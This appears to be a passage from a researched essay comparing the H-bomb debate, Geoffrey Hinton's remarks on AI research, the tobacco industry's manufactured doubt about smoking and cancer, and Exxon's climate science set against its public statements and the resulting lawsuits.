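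In York's worst plausible case, the Russians would still have tested their hydrogen bomb in 1955. The United States, alarmed by an earlier Soviet test in 1953, would have caught up within about five months. Meanwhile, it would have had a fission bomb with the force of 500,000 tons of TNT and a much larger stockpile. At the end of 1950, America had 298 atomic bombs and the Soviet Union had five. York wrote in the 1970s, when he knew the dates of the Soviet tests, and his timetable for a world without Mike is partly guesswork. Nobody could have relied on it in 1949. Still, the committee had reached much the same conclusion then, that America could safely wait, and its opponents mostly responded by asserting that it could not.

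### Hinton and the remark

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, explained his own work in similar terms. The New Yorker reported in 2015 that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had asked him why he continued with research he expected governments to use to terrorise people. Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". The magazine's writer noticed the similarity to Oppenheimer's sentence and quoted it.

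When Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers of AI, he told The New York Times that he used to answer questions about those dangers by paraphrasing Oppenheimer's remark that when you see something technically sweet, you go ahead and do it. The newspaper reported that he no longer said this. He had thought that AI smarter than people was at least 30 to 50 years away, but had changed his mind. He said he now consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't.

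## Tobacco companies and their scientists

American cigarette companies told the public for more than forty years that nobody had proved smoking harmful, while many of their own scientists believed that it caused cancer. The advisers who opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949, by contrast, told their government what they feared. In 2006 a federal judge ruled that the cigarette companies' statements were fraudulent, and critics such as Guest now compare AI companies to the tobacco industry. The cigarette companies' files are enormous, but the chemists, lawyers and chief executives of a single firm often knew different things, so a document in a firm's files does not always show what its chief executive believed.

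### The evidence by 1953

Lung cancer was rare in 1900. Among British men over 45 it became six times as common between 1930 and 1945, according to *Medicine and the Public*, and some doctors at first attributed the rise to better diagnosis. In 1950 two teams looked for a link with smoking by comparing people with and without the disease.

Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill questioned patients in London hospitals, including 649 men with lung cancer and 649 men of similar age with other illnesses. Only two of the men with lung cancer were non-smokers, compared with 27 of the others. The odds of being a smoker were therefore about 14 times as high in the cancer group, though this figure is imprecise because it depends on just two men. In the United States, Ernst Wynder and the surgeon Evarts Graham found that 1.3% of 605 men with lung cancer were non-smokers, compared with 14.6% of other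 male patients. *Tobacco and the invention of quitting* points out that they concluded only that "excessive and prolonged use" of tobacco seemed to be an important factor. Graham, a heavy smoker who had doubted the link, gave up cigarettes but died of lung cancer in 1957.

These comparisons could not show whether smoke contained anything that could cause cancer. In December 1953 Wynder, Graham and Adele Croninger reported that they had painted tar from cigarette smoke on the backs of 81 mice, and that 44% developed skin cancer. None of the mice they painted with the solvent alone did. The obvious objection was that tar might not affect human lungs the way it affects mouse skin.

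Another objection was that some hidden trait might make people both more likely to smoke and more prone to cancer. The statistician Ronald Fisher, who advised the British tobacco industry, thought the trait might be genetic. Jerome Cornfield and his colleagues answered him in 1959. Suppose a gene multiplies the risk of lung cancer by R, and a share p of smokers and a smaller share q of non-smokers carry it. If smoking itself doesn't affect the risk, the smokers' risk divided by the non-smokers' risk is (1 + p(R − 1)) / (1 + q(R − 1)). This ratio cannot exceed p/q, however large R is. Smokers had about nine times the risk, so the gene would have to be at least nine times as common among them. If 10% of non-smokers carried it, at least 90% of smokers would have to, and nobody had found such a gene.

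Sources differ on when it was proved that smoking causes cancer. *Molecular mechanisms of the preventable causes of cancer in the United States* dates scientific acceptance to 1954. *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer* recounts that in 1957 a study group that included members of the American Cancer Society and the National Cancer Institute declared the evidence "beyond a reasonable doubt". In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2006), Gladys Kessler, the judge who tried the fraud case, found that there was no consensus until the surgeon general's report of 1964.

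### The Plaza Hotel and the Frank Statement

On 14 December 1953, after the popular press had reported the findings, the heads of almost every large American cigarette maker met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. Liggett stayed away, according to Trinity College's *Fake News*, but it later joined the joint effort. The companies hired a public relations firm, Hill & Knowlton. One of the firm's planning memos, quoted in the D.C. Circuit's *USA v. Council for Tobacco Research, et al* (2009), records an agreement that no company would advertise its cigarettes as less risky than a competitor's.

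Until then, cigarette companies had commonly used health as a selling point. In 1943, for example, Philip Morris told smokers that its brand was safer. The agreement left each company with less to gain from finding out which cigarettes did the least harm. It didn't last, and within a few years the companies were competing to sell filtered and low-tar cigarettes.

Hill & Knowlton's staff considered attacking the researchers personally or simply assuring people that cigarettes were safe. They rejected both ideas because they thought the public would discount anything that looked like advertising, according to an extract from a history by Allan Brandt published by History News Network. They thought people would trust science because it seemed disinterested, so they advised the industry to take control of the science.

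The companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" on 4 January 1954, a full-page advertisement that ran in 448 newspapers and reached an estimated 43 million Americans, about a quarter of the population. The companies wrote that the mouse experiments were not conclusive, that lung cancer might have many causes, and that there was no proof smoking was one of them. They called people's health a "basic responsibility, paramount to every other consideration in our business", and said they believed their products were "not injurious to health".

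The companies also promised, through the Tobacco Industry Research Committee (1954), to pay for research into "all phases of tobacco use and health". They said a scientist of "unimpeachable integrity and national repute" would direct it, with advice from a board of scientists who had no stake in the cigarette business. In a speech that year, George Weissman, a vice-president of Philip Morris, said the company would "stop business tomorrow" if it knew it was selling a harmful product. Kehoe had promised much the same about leaded gasoline in 1925.

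In January 1954, one could still argue that nobody had proved the link between smoking and lung cancer. The company presidents' beliefs are harder to check, because few of them left private statements from that winter. The companies' promise of research is easier to check, because it can be compared with what they did afterward.

### What the chemists concluded

Claude Teague, a young chemist at R.J. Reynolds, surveyed 78 scientific papers on smoking and cancer early in 1953, months before the Plaza meeting. He concluded that the clinical studies tended to confirm a link between heavy, prolonged smoking and lung cancer. He called the animal tests "extensive though inconclusive", but thought they indicated that tobacco probably contained carcinogens. Teague was a junior employee reviewing published work, but he had taken the evidence seriously before Reynolds helped tell the public that there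 was no proof.

By 1956 his colleague Alan Rodgman had identified several polycyclic aromatic hydrocarbons, a family of chemicals that includes known carcinogens, in the smoke of the company's Camel cigarettes. He wrote that Reynolds needed a way to remove all or nearly all of them. In 1959 he saw a "distinct possibility" that they caused cancer in the human lung, and by 1962 he considered the evidence against cigarettes overwhelming. He also told his superiors that much of the department's data remained unpublished because it concerned carcinogens.

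In 1958 three scientists from the British industry toured laboratories in the United States and Canada. They reported that, with one exception, everyone they met believed that smoking caused lung cancer, at least in the sense that it was a necessary step in the chain of events. They visited researchers outside the industry as well as inside it, though their report is often cited as a survey of tobacco company scientists. The report shows that the British companies had heard by 1958 that informed Americans, including some who worked for their competitors, mostly accepted the link.

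In 1961 Helmut Wakeham, the research director at Philip Morris, proposed reducing the carcinogens in smoke. He expected this to take seven to ten years, according to an extract from Richard Kluger's history. Like Rodgman, Wakeham responded to the danger by trying to make a safer cigarette. This was a real change of conduct, like one an engineer might make after finding a fault. But customers kept smoking the existing cigarettes in the meantime, and nobody warned them about the carcinogens.

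### DeNoble's rats

In 1980 Philip Morris hired Victor DeNoble, a behavioural scientist, to look for a nicotine substitute that would affect the brain in the same way but strain the heart less. DeNoble and his colleague Paul Mele first had to measure how strongly nicotine itself attracted animals. They inserted a tube into a vein in each rat and gave the rats a lever that delivered a small dose of nicotine. The rats learned to press the lever, but pressed it much less when the researchers replaced the nicotine with salt water or gave them a drug that blocks nicotine's effects in the brain.

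Scientists use this test to find out whether a drug is reinforcing, meaning that an animal will work to get more of it. Cocaine and heroin are reinforcing too. DeNoble and Mele did not find that the rats became physically dependent. Many experts at the time still considered physical dependence necessary for addiction, and the company later used this result in its defence.

In 1983 Philip Morris made DeNoble withdraw a paper on the experiments that a journal had already accepted. In April 1984 the company closed the laboratory and had the animals killed. Confidentiality agreements kept the two men from speaking about the work until 1994, when Philip Morris released them under pressure from Congress. Other laboratories had already shown that animals would work to get nicotine, so the finding was not unique. But the public would probably have paid more attention to the same result if it had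 come from Philip Morris.

### Lawyers, marketers and chief executives

Some of the frankest statements came from non-scientists. In July 1963 Addison Yeaman, the general counsel of Brown & Williamson, wrote in a confidential memo that the company was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". He thought it very unlikely that anyone would show that smoke played no part in cancer, and he proposed a large research programme to find and remove the harmful ingredients.

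The surgeon general's committee was then preparing its report, but Brown & Williamson decided not to send the committee the nicotine research that Yeaman had been reading. The report's chapter *Characterization of the Tobacco Habit* classified smoking as a habit rather than an addiction. The surgeon general did not call nicotine addictive until 1988.

An unsigned Brown & Williamson proposal of 1969 contains the industry's best-known sentence, "Doubt is our product." Its author was planning a publicity campaign and described it in marketing terms, with the general public as the customer and the "body of fact" against cigarettes already in people's minds as the competition. The author conceded that the company knew of nothing to support a claim that cigarettes were good for anyone. The proposal is excellent evidence of strategy but weaker evidence of private beliefs about the risk, because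 its author also described the campaign's message as the truth, well stated, and could have sincerely thought the case against smoking was exaggerated.

The evidence about Joseph Cullman, the president of Philip Morris, is more direct. In a 1971 television interview, he denied that smoking endangered pregnant women or their babies. The D.C. Circuit noted that Wakeham had given him contrary information two years earlier. In 1977 a company lawyer warned Cullman that a project paid for by several of the companies had concluded that cigarette smoke causes emphysema.

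On 14 April 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies testified under oath to a congressional subcommittee, and each said he believed nicotine was not addictive. To convict any of them of perjury, prosecutors would have had to prove what he really believed, and the Justice Department never brought charges. Kessler excluded six instances of testimony to Congress from her findings of fraud, because the law protects attempts to influence the government.

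### How the companies kept the question open

Historians call the industry's method manufactured doubt. It involves paying for research and publicising uncertainties, some of them real, to make the public think the main question is still unanswered. The industry needed respectable scientists to study other questions and needed to keep its own most damaging results from the public.

The research committee promised in the Frank Statement became the companies' main source of respectable science. Hill & Knowlton ran it from one floor below its own offices in the Empire State Building, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*. The companies chose the scientific advisory board and appointed nobody known to think that smoking caused disease. The board's first chairman, the geneticist Clarence Cook Little, testified in 1960 that the committee had conducted no studies of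 tobacco smoke because nobody had proved that smoke was carcinogenic.

The industry's Council for Tobacco Research gave grants for research on cancer and heart disease in general, and much of the work was competent. But in a 1989 survey, only about one in six of the scientists it funded said their research had anything to do with smoking and health. In 1970 the research director of Philip Morris wrote that the industry was interested in "evidence which we believe denies the allegation that cigarette smoking causes disease".

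Little's standard of proof was also impossible to meet. The industry dismissed comparisons of smokers and non-smokers as mere statistics, and Little considered animal experiments relevant only to animals. The remaining option was to make randomly chosen people smoke for thirty years and see how many got cancer, which would have been unethical. The general counsel of Philip Morris narrowed the question further by saying that nobody had found an ingredient, "as found in tobacco or smoke", that caused human disease. Smoke contains thousands of chemicals that may act together, so his claim could be true even if smoke as a whole was killing people.

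The companies sent some of the most sensitive work abroad. In 1970 Wakeham recommended that Philip Morris buy a laboratory in Cologne, where it could do things it was "reluctant to do in this country", and the company bought it the following year. In 1982 a laboratory sponsored by Philip Morris concluded that the smoke drifting from the end of a cigarette was more irritating or toxic than the smoke smokers inhaled.

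Lawyers controlled much of the rest. *Smoking and health a potpourri of industry thought* (2025), from the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society, reproduces a trade commentary that called attorneys "the final censor on industry efforts". In the introduction to her ruling, reprinted in Clear The Air's *Findings from United States v. Philip Morris* (2006), Kessler wrote that lawyers told scientists what to study, checked their papers before publication and paid friendly witnesses through research grants. They also claimed attorney-client privilege, which keeps a client's communications with a lawyer confidential, for documents that didn't qualify. Such arrangements affect the documentary record as well as the science, because legal discovery can produce only what a company has kept and failed to shield.

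An executive in this system could truthfully say that the industry was spending millions on research and that its scientists had not reported a final answer. Bandura's observation that people in authority arrange not to be told fits some of the companies but not Cullman, who was told.

### What Judge Kessler found

The federal government sued nine manufacturers and two trade organisations in September 1999 under a racketeering law written mainly for organised crime. The trial began in 2004 and lasted about nine months. In that time, 84 witnesses testified in court, and there were almost 14,000 exhibits. Before the trial, Judge Gladys Kessler fined Philip Morris $2.75 million because eleven senior executives and officers had failed to preserve documents, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Litigation Against Tobacco Companies*.

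In August 2006 Kessler ruled that the companies had conspired to deceive the public. They had falsely denied that smoking and second-hand smoke caused disease, that nicotine was addictive, that they controlled its dose and that they marketed to young people. They had also falsely presented "light" cigarettes as less harmful, and had suppressed documents and research. But the government failed to prove that they had deliberately held back safer cigarette designs. Kessler also found that Liggett had left the conspiracy by admitting that smoking was addictive and caused cancer, and by cooperating with the authorities.

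Fraud requires intent, and the D.C. Circuit held that a company's intent depends on what particular people in it knew. Some of the evidence of that knowledge was direct. The Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying group, told the public that a 1981 study linking second-hand smoke to lung cancer contained a statistical error, but industry consultants said the institute knew the study was correct and had no such error. The institute's head of public relations had warned its president that somebody might find that "we are making false or misleading statements to promote the sale of cigarettes".

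Most of the evidence of intent was circumstantial. Company research supported a conclusion, employees accepted it in internal memos, and then a senior executive publicly denied it. Kessler thought it absurd to suggest that people so senior had not known their statements were false. William Farone, a scientist Philip Morris hired in 1976 to help develop a less hazardous cigarette, testified that none of the executives he spoke to had challenged the evidence that smoking caused disease. Farone was recalling these conversations decades later, partly as an expert witness, but Kessler found him credible and the memos supported his account.

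The appeals judges upheld most of the ruling in 2009. They doubted that a court could infer an intention to deceive by combining what different employees knew, but they found enough evidence about senior officials without doing so. They also held that reckless disregard for the truth was sufficient. The ruling therefore does not establish that every executive who denied the danger privately believed it was real, because some may not have cared whether their denials were true.

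The penalties were mild. An earlier appeals decision had prevented Kessler from taking the companies' past profits, and the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* described the result as largely a moral victory. Kessler banned terms such as "light" and "low tar" and ordered the companies to publish corrective statements on five topics. After more than a decade of appeals, newspapers and television networks began carrying the statements in late 2017. One of them reads, "Smoking kills, on average, 1,200 Americans. Every day." The companies had persuaded the appeals court to remove a preface saying that they had deliberately deceived the public.

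In March 2025 an Ontario court approved a settlement of C$32.5 billion between three tobacco companies and the provinces, territories and smokers who had claims against them. The companies had sought creditor protection in 2019, after losing an appeal in two Quebec class actions. The settlement determined who would be paid and how much, so it adds little to the evidence about what executives believed.

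### How much of the defence holds

R.J. Reynolds (2010) asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, arguing that nobody had shown that any individual said something he believed to be false. Altria Group, Philip Morris's parent company, asked in its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2010) whether a corporation could intend fraud if no particular person in it did. The court declined to hear the case. The appeals judges had already pointed to particular people, such as Cullman, but the companies' argument is stronger for executives who left no record of what they had been told.

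Disbelief was certainly possible in the early years. Edwin Jacobs, an industry lawyer, recalled that many officials in 1953 thought the charges were unfounded and that science would eventually disprove them. Many executives smoked, which is some evidence that they weren't afraid, although people dependent on nicotine often keep smoking after accepting the danger. Self-deception may also explain some of the denials, as it may have in the leaded gasoline industry. It explains fewer of the denials made after the companies' research directors had accepted the evidence and started looking for carcinogens to remove.

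The companies also argued that much of the evidence was public. The surgeon general announced in 1964 that smoking caused lung cancer in men, and packets carried a warning from 1966. But the companies kept disputing the link with cancer, and a customer could easily take their denials as a reason to wait. The judge in the Quebec cases thought the Canadian public did not really know about the risk of disease until 1980, or about dependence until 1996. During the American appeal, the companies argued that their denials could not have mattered to a reasonable smoker because everyone already knew the truth. The judges replied that the subject was plainly important to anyone deciding whether to smoke.

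This defence is weakest for light cigarettes. The official tar and nicotine ratings came from machines that took puffs of a fixed size. Smokers wanted their usual dose of nicotine, so they drew harder on a light cigarette, inhaled more deeply or covered the ventilation holes with their fingers, mostly without noticing. British American Tobacco's researchers described this compensation in a 1978 memo. Farone testified that the industry understood it better than government scientists did, and that his superiors at Philip Morris tried to keep the company from acknowledging it publicly. The companies kept selling light brands to people worried about their health, some of whom might otherwise have quit.

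## Exxon and other fossil fuel companies

Exxon, then the largest American oil company, began studying global warming in the late 1970s. Its scientists broadly agreed with those in universities and, unlike most tobacco company chemists, published much of their work. But from the late 1980s, the company's executives told the public that the science was too uncertain to justify drastic action. Campaigners say "Exxon knew", which is accurate about the company's scientists and the managers they briefed. It is less clear what the chief executives privately believed, or how to interpret the fact that engineers designed oil and gas platforms for higher seas.

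### What the scientists told management

Carbon dioxide from burning coal, oil and gas traps heat that would otherwise escape into space. James Black, a senior scientist at Exxon, explained this to the company's Management Committee in July 1977. In a written version the next year, he said scientists generally agreed that burning fossil fuels was the most likely way people were changing the climate. He expected a doubling of carbon dioxide to warm the planet by 2 or 3°C, and thought governments might have five to ten years before they faced hard decisions about energy.

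Black was summarising other people's research. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), describe one of the graphs he used, which a climate scientist had published four months before the briefing. It showed carbon dioxide making the earth hotter than at any time in at least 150,000 years.

Exxon then started its own research. Henry Shaw, who helped plan it, wrote in 1978 that the company needed a credible team that could "carry bad news, if any, to the corporation". In 1979 Exxon fitted a supertanker, the *Esso Atlantic*, with instruments that measured carbon dioxide in the air and surface water along its route. Scientists were unsure how much of the carbon dioxide emitted by people was absorbed by the sea. Inside Climate News reported in 2015 that the project cost more than $1 million. Exxon ended it in 1982, when an oil glut was reducing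 its income, and concentrated on computer models. Exxon did more than the makers of leaded gasoline had done, since it paid for research that might have harmed its business and worked on it with Columbia University.

In September 1982 Roger Cohen, who ran one of Exxon's laboratories, told colleagues that most scientists expected a doubling of carbon dioxide to cause about 3°C of warming, give or take 1.5°C. He said Exxon's own model had produced a consistent result. He thought the company had an ethical duty to let its scientists publish this, and they did.

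Two months later M. B. Glaser, a manager in environmental affairs, sent Exxon's management a primer on the greenhouse effect, marked for company use only. It included a temperature projection that Exxon's scientists had produced for the corporate planning department. Glaser wrote that preventing the warming would require major cuts in fossil fuel use, and that some possible effects, such as the melting of Antarctic ice, would be catastrophic. But he wrote that large changes in energy use would be premature while so much was uncertain. A panel of the US National Academy of Sciences gave similar advice in 1983, so Exxon's decision to wait at that point does not show bad faith.

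### How good the projections were

Supran and his colleagues wanted to know how accurate Exxon's forecasts had been. They searched 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers by the company's employees for temperature projections that also specified the expected rise in greenhouse gases. They found 16, in seven internal memos from 1977 to 1985 and five papers from 1985 to 2003. Company scientists had built or run the models behind 12 of the projections, usually with university colleagues, and had taken the other four from outside research.

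The first test compared the projected warming per decade with the measured warming, from the year of each document to 2019 or the end of the projection. A projection counted as accurate if the difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Ten of the 16 projections were accurate, two were too high and four were too low.

A forecaster can also get the temperature right by luck, for example by expecting too much carbon dioxide but too weak a response to it. The second test therefore compared the warming with the extra heating that caused it. For carbon dioxide, this heating in watts per square metre is about 5.35 × ln(new concentration ÷ old concentration), or 3.7 for a doubling. For example, a projection might show 0.6°C of warming as carbon dioxide rises from 340 to 410 parts per million. That rise adds about 1 watt per square metre, so the projection implies 0.6 × 3.7, or about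 2.2°C, of warming for a doubling. Twelve of the 16 projections passed this test.

Several projections were high and low versions of the same forecast. When Supran and colleagues counted each graph or table once, 10 of the 12 passed the first test and 9 passed the second. Their headline figure, that 63 to 83% of the projections were accurate, comes from this.

Vague projections pass such tests more easily than precise ones, because a wide range is more likely to include the right answer. The study therefore also gave each projection a skill score, which compares its error with the error of predicting no warming. A perfect projection scores 100%, and one that does no better than predicting no warming scores zero. The projection in Glaser's primer narrowly failed the first test but had a skill score of 82%, so its error was less than a fifth of the error of predicting no warming.

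| Projections | Average skill, warming over time | Average skill, warming relative to heating |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 reported by the company's scientists | 67% | 67% |
| The 12 from models they built or ran | 72% | 75% |
| 18 academic and government projections, 1970 to 2007 | 69% | 69% |
| James Hansen's three scenarios of 1988 (range) | 38 to 66% | 28 to 81% |

The 16 projections from Exxon's scientists averaged 0.20 ± 0.04°C of warming per decade, and the 18 academic and government projections averaged 0.19 ± 0.03°C. Two of the 18 were also among Exxon's 16, but leaving them out made almost no difference. Exxon's own models scored slightly higher than the independent ones, but the gap is too small to mean much.

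The projection that Black showed the Management Committee in 1977 had the worst score, −22%. It predicted so much warming that a forecast of no warming would have been more accurate. The executives' first briefing therefore overstated how fast the planet would warm, and the good forecasts came later.

A manager reading an accurate forecast in 1982 could not have known it would prove right. Exxon scientists' estimates of when the warming would become detectable are better evidence of what the company should have believed later. Between 1979 and 1985, ten internal reports and one paper estimated when human-caused warming would stand out from natural variation, and the median answer was 2000, give or take five years. In 1995, within that range, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body, announced that scientists had detected it. Yet in 2004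 ExxonMobil, formed when Exxon merged with Mobil in 1999, still said that scientific uncertainties limited its ability to judge the human role.

### What the executives said

In 1988, the year Hansen told Congress that global warming had begun, an internal Exxon public affairs memo proposed to "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions". Cigarette companies had used the same method. Lee Raymond, chief executive from 1993 to 2005, said in 1999 that climate projections relied on "completely unproven climate models, or, more often, sheer speculation". In a 2005 television interview, he mentioned sunspots and the earth's wobble as natural causes of variation, and said that scientists could not yet tell whether people were responsible for the warming.

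His successor, Rex Tillerson, said in 2015 that nobody really knew how the effects of 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from those of 450, because the models were not good enough. Exxon had projected in 1982 that 600 parts per million would cause 1.3°C more warming than 450. The company's scientists acknowledged about as much uncertainty as independent scientists did, but Supran and colleagues found no document in which Exxon's scientists suggested that human-caused warming would not happen.

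These statements misrepresented the science, but they do not prove that Raymond was lying about his own opinion. The journalist Steve Coll portrays him as a convinced sceptic in *Private Empire*, his history of the company. Raymond was a chemical engineer with access to some of the best climate modellers in the industry. If he sincerely disbelieved them, he was mistaken or self-deceived, and what he told people conflicted with what he could have learned rather than with what he believed.

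According to historical studies that Supran and colleagues cite, the American oil industry's trade association also knew of possible global warming by the 1950s, the coal industry by the 1960s, and Shell by the 1980s. Not every company responded as Exxon did. In May 1997 BP's chief executive, John Browne, said in a speech at Stanford University that the time to consider climate policy was before anyone had conclusively proved the link with greenhouse gases. BP continued to produce oil, so there was still a gap between what Browne believed and what he did, but he had stopped disputing the danger. His speech also weakens the excuse that an oil company could not survive admitting the problem.

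### The study of 187 documents

Supran and Oreskes had already compared Exxon's private and public statements in 2017, in *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*. ExxonMobil had responded to critics by publishing some of its old documents and inviting people to read them and judge for themselves. Supran and Oreskes read those and others, 187 in all, and classified each by its position on whether climate change was real and human-caused. After allowing for reasonable doubt, they found that 83% of the scientific papers and 80% of the internal documents acknowledged that it was. Only 12% of the company's advertorials in The New York Times did so, while 81% expressed doubt.

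Advertorials are paid advertisements written like opinion articles. For years, a quarter-page advertorial ran on the newspaper's opinion pages every Thursday. The Intercept (2019) lists titles such as "Apocalypse no" and "Climate change: a degree of uncertainty".

ExxonMobil's best objection was that Mobil had paid for the advertorials before the 1999 merger, while most of the internal documents came from Exxon, so differences between the two did not show a company contradicting itself. ExxonMobil also hired Kimberly Neuendorf, who had written a leading textbook on this kind of content analysis, to review the study. She concluded that it was unreliable, biased and impossible to generalise from. She objected, among other things, that Supran and Oreskes had classified the documents themselves despite already holding strong views about the company, and that they had compared very different kinds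 of text.

The two researchers replied in 2020 that they had checked how consistently they classified the documents and had published the results. They also analysed more documents and found that Mobil had done mainstream climate research while challenging that science in its advertorials. They found that Exxon had also spread doubt before the merger, and that the merged company continued to do so.

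The reply largely answers the point about separate companies, and Raymond's statements would have answered it anyway, because he ran Exxon before the merger. The complaint about bias is harder to dismiss, because Supran and Oreskes have both supported the campaign to sell off investments in fossil fuel companies and advised on some of the lawsuits against the industry, as they disclose in the 2023 paper. It would have been better if people who did not know where each passage came from had done the classifying. But the gap between 80% and 12% is too large for a few doubtful classifications to explain. An advertisement has less room for detail than a scientific paper, but that does not excuse making it misleading.

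ExxonMobil spokesman Alan Jeffers raised a different objection, saying it was "not a credible thesis" that the company had definitive knowledge before the world's scientists did (quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Pressure on Exxon Over Climate Change Intensifies With New Documents*). He is right, but the 2023 study claims only that Exxon knew as much as other scientists. His point does mean that Exxon was not hiding a unique discovery. Anyone could read its scientists' papers, so the concealment consisted mainly of telling a general audience that respectable science was weaker than it was.

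### Platforms, a gas field and Arctic ice

The Los Angeles Times reported in 2015 that oil companies had been preparing their equipment for global warming while they opposed limits on emissions. In 1989 Shell was redesigning a North Sea gas platform to be a metre or two higher because it expected sea levels to rise. In the mid-1990s Mobil engineers planned the Sable gas project off Nova Scotia, with Shell and a Canadian subsidiary of Exxon as partners. The engineers wrote that designers could assume the sea would rise half a metre over the project's 25-year life. In 1997 Mobil argued in advertising that climate science was too uncertain to justify a plan that might damage the economy.

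The same newspaper reported that Ken Croasdale, an ice specialist at Exxon's Canadian subsidiary, studied how warming would affect Arctic operations. He expected a longer open-water season, which would make drilling in the Beaufort Sea cheaper, but also higher waves and thawing ground that could damage buildings and pipelines. *New Documents Expose Exxon's Attempt to Suppress Damning Climate Evidence* (Regunberg, 2026) discusses a 1992 paper on how melting Arctic ice could affect the company's profits.

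Such plans do not show that the companies expected the sea to rise as far as the designs allowed, even though they were spending their own money. Engineers routinely design for events they think unlikely. Suppose that raising a platform costs $20 million and that losing it to a wave would cost $3 billion. Raising it is worthwhile if it prevents even a 0.7% chance of losing the platform. The figure for Sable looks like this kind of safety margin. In 1990 the IPCC expected seas to rise by about 6 centimetres a decade, or 15 centimetres in 25 years, and Mobil's engineers allowed for more than three times as much.

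Different people also wrote these specifications and the advertisements, and they may never have met. The plans were not particularly secret. The New York Times reported on Shell's platform in 1989, and Croasdale presented his work at conferences.

Still, the designs show that people well outside Exxon's and Mobil's research laboratories took warming seriously enough to plan for it, and that the companies did not need scientific certainty before protecting their own property. Yet when the public considered precautions against the same danger, Mobil argued in advertisements that uncertainty was a reason to wait. The companies could fairly reply that cutting the world's use of fossil fuels costs far more than raising a platform, but that does not support the claim that nobody knew enough to act.

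### The New York case

New York's attorney general sued ExxonMobil in 2018 for misleading investors. The case concerned the proxy cost of carbon, an assumed future price on emissions that companies use to judge whether an investment will still be profitable if governments restrict fossil fuels. ExxonMobil had told investors it applied such a cost. The state alleged that the company had used lower figures, or none, in some internal planning, which would have made its projects look safer than they were. ExxonMobil answered that it used two measures, one to estimate world energy demand and another to estimate the expenses of particular projects.

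The trial, which had no jury, lasted from 22 October to 7 November 2019. At the end the state dropped the two claims that required it to prove an intention to deceive. On 10 December Justice Barry Ostrager ruled against the state on the remaining claims, which did not require that proof. He found that the state had not shown that ExxonMobil made any important misstatement that would have misled a reasonable investor.

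ExxonMobil clearly won the case, but on a narrow question. Ostrager did not decide whether the company had misled the public about climate science. He wrote that this was "a securities fraud case, not a climate change case" and that he was not absolving ExxonMobil of responsibility for its emissions. He also praised the diligence of its employees, and the company quoted that praise in 2023 when reporters asked about the study of its projections. But its employees' careful accounting in the 2010s has little bearing on whether Raymond described the science honestly in 1999.

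### The deception suits in December 2026

The oil companies Exxon and Suncor say that nearly 60 state and local governments have brought climate suits against the industry, according to Claims Journal's *Facing Climate Lawsuits, Big Oil Again Turns to Supreme Court* (2026). Kusnetz (2026), in *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies*, counts more than two dozen similar claims. That number may be lower because governments sometimes sue together. The Center for Climate Integrity, a campaign group, lists new suits, suits in discovery and dismissed suits in *Big Oil Accountability Lawsuits*. In July 2026, Yoder wrote in *As climate lawsuits advance, the oil industry enters 'panic mode'* that oil executives might soon have to defend themselves to a jury.

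The Supreme Court may end many of these cases before that happens. The city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued Exxon and Suncor in 2018, accusing them of selling fossil fuels while misleading the public about their effects. Boulder wants money for costs such as infrastructure repairs and emergency response. Colorado's highest court let the suit go ahead in 2025. The companies appealed, with the Trump administration's support, arguing that the Constitution and the federal Clean Air Act prevent a state from applying its own law to harm from worldwide emissions.

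The justices heard the case on 5 October 2026. Drugmand (2026), in *Big Oil And Boulder, Colorado Face Off At US Supreme Court*, reports that several of them doubted the broadest constitutional argument, and Elena Kagan asked what text or precedent supported it. But Brett Kavanaugh suggested that Boulder faced a "wall of precedents" limiting state suits over pollution that crosses state borders. The Associated Press' *U.S. Supreme Court weighs local governments' climate change lawsuits* (2026) describes key justices as wary of how far the litigation might spread, but torn over the legal questions.

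The court had apparently not ruled by early December. It could decide that it has no power to hear the case yet, because Colorado's courts have not finished with it. The justices could also split four to four, because Samuel Alito, who owns shares in other oil companies, is not taking part. A tie would leave the Colorado decision in place. No decision at this stage will establish whether Exxon deceived anyone.

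The outcome of such suits depends largely on whether judges think the claims are about selling fuel or about what the companies told people. This matches the distinction between continuing dangerous work and concealing the danger. Boulder's lawyer told the justices that his case was about deception, not emissions. The justices kept returning to emissions, but they also had difficulty explaining how the case differed from the tobacco and opioid cases, according to Law360's *Justices Fret Any Climate Tort Ruling Will Open Pandora's Box*.

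On 2 November a judge in Oregon accepted the distinction when she denied all but one of more than 20 motions to dismiss Multnomah County's lawsuit. The county is asking oil companies and trade associations for more than $51 billion over harms that include the deadly heatwave of 2021. The judge wrote that the alleged misrepresentations and failures to warn are the "gravamen", or core, of the claims, although emissions are part of how the harm came about (order quoted in Multnomah County, 2026).

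Treating deception as the wrong makes it easier to blame Exxon for its own conduct, but harder to show that the wrong caused harm. The county will have to show that the companies' statements led people to burn more fuel than they would have otherwise, and that the extra emissions contributed to its losses. Smokers mostly harmed themselves, whereas Exxon's customers, along with those of every other oil, gas and coal company, add to warming that affects everyone.

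The Massachusetts attorney general sued Exxon in October 2019, partly under consumer protection law, accusing it of deceptive advertising and of misleading investors about the risks of climate change. Exxon called the complaint baseless and politically motivated, Legal Newsline reported. The case is still in its pretrial stages. In April 2025, the court ordered the consulting firm McKinsey to hand over documents, according to the Climate Litigation Database. *New Documents Add to Evidence in Climate Deception Case Against ExxonMobil* (Kusnetz, 2026) reports that the state's filings already include previously undisclosed papers on Exxon's internal deliberations.

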